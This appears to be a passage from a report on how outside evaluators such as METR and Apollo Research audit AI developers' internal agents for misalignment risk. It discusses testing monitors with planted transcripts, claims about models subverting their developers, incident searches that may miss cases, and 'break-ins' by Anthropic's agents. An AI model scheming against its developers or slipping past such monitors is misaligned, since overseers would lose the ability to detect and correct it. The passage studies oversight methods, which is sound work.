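Outside auditors usually have neither the transcripts nor the snapshots that these methods require. To test how well an outsider could do, OpenAI ran its simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. That is surprisingly good for ordinary chat, but a public collection probably contains little that resembles a company's internal agents.

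Outside auditors can do more if the developer gives them internal access. METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. An assessment with that purpose could have two stages. The evaluators would first survey the developer's internal record of incidents, alerts and test results. They would then look for signs that this record understates the risk, for instance by planting harmful transcripts to see whether the monitors catch them or by restarting agents from recorded points. The second stage matters because a list of incidents could be short either because few happened or because the developer's searches missed most of them.

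To fill the gaps that logs leave, an auditor needs the kind of access METR has in its investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different starting point, in which evaluators working inside a company try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer should be able to make about models subverting their own developers:

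- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
- No model attempted it while working inside the company.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

Evaluators could check the first and third claims mostly against old records, but they would need new runs to check the second. The fourth claim is about the search's recall. Without that claim, a search that found no problems would be weak support for the third.

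An auditor can do much less with a developer's written summary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, partly on the grounds that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument uses the record of some agents to judge others, and the report's listed limitations included the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale.

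Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Even this limited access showed them examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

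METR had much more information about another part of the report, which covers AI that automates AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,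 saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to read it. Outside readers therefore can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.
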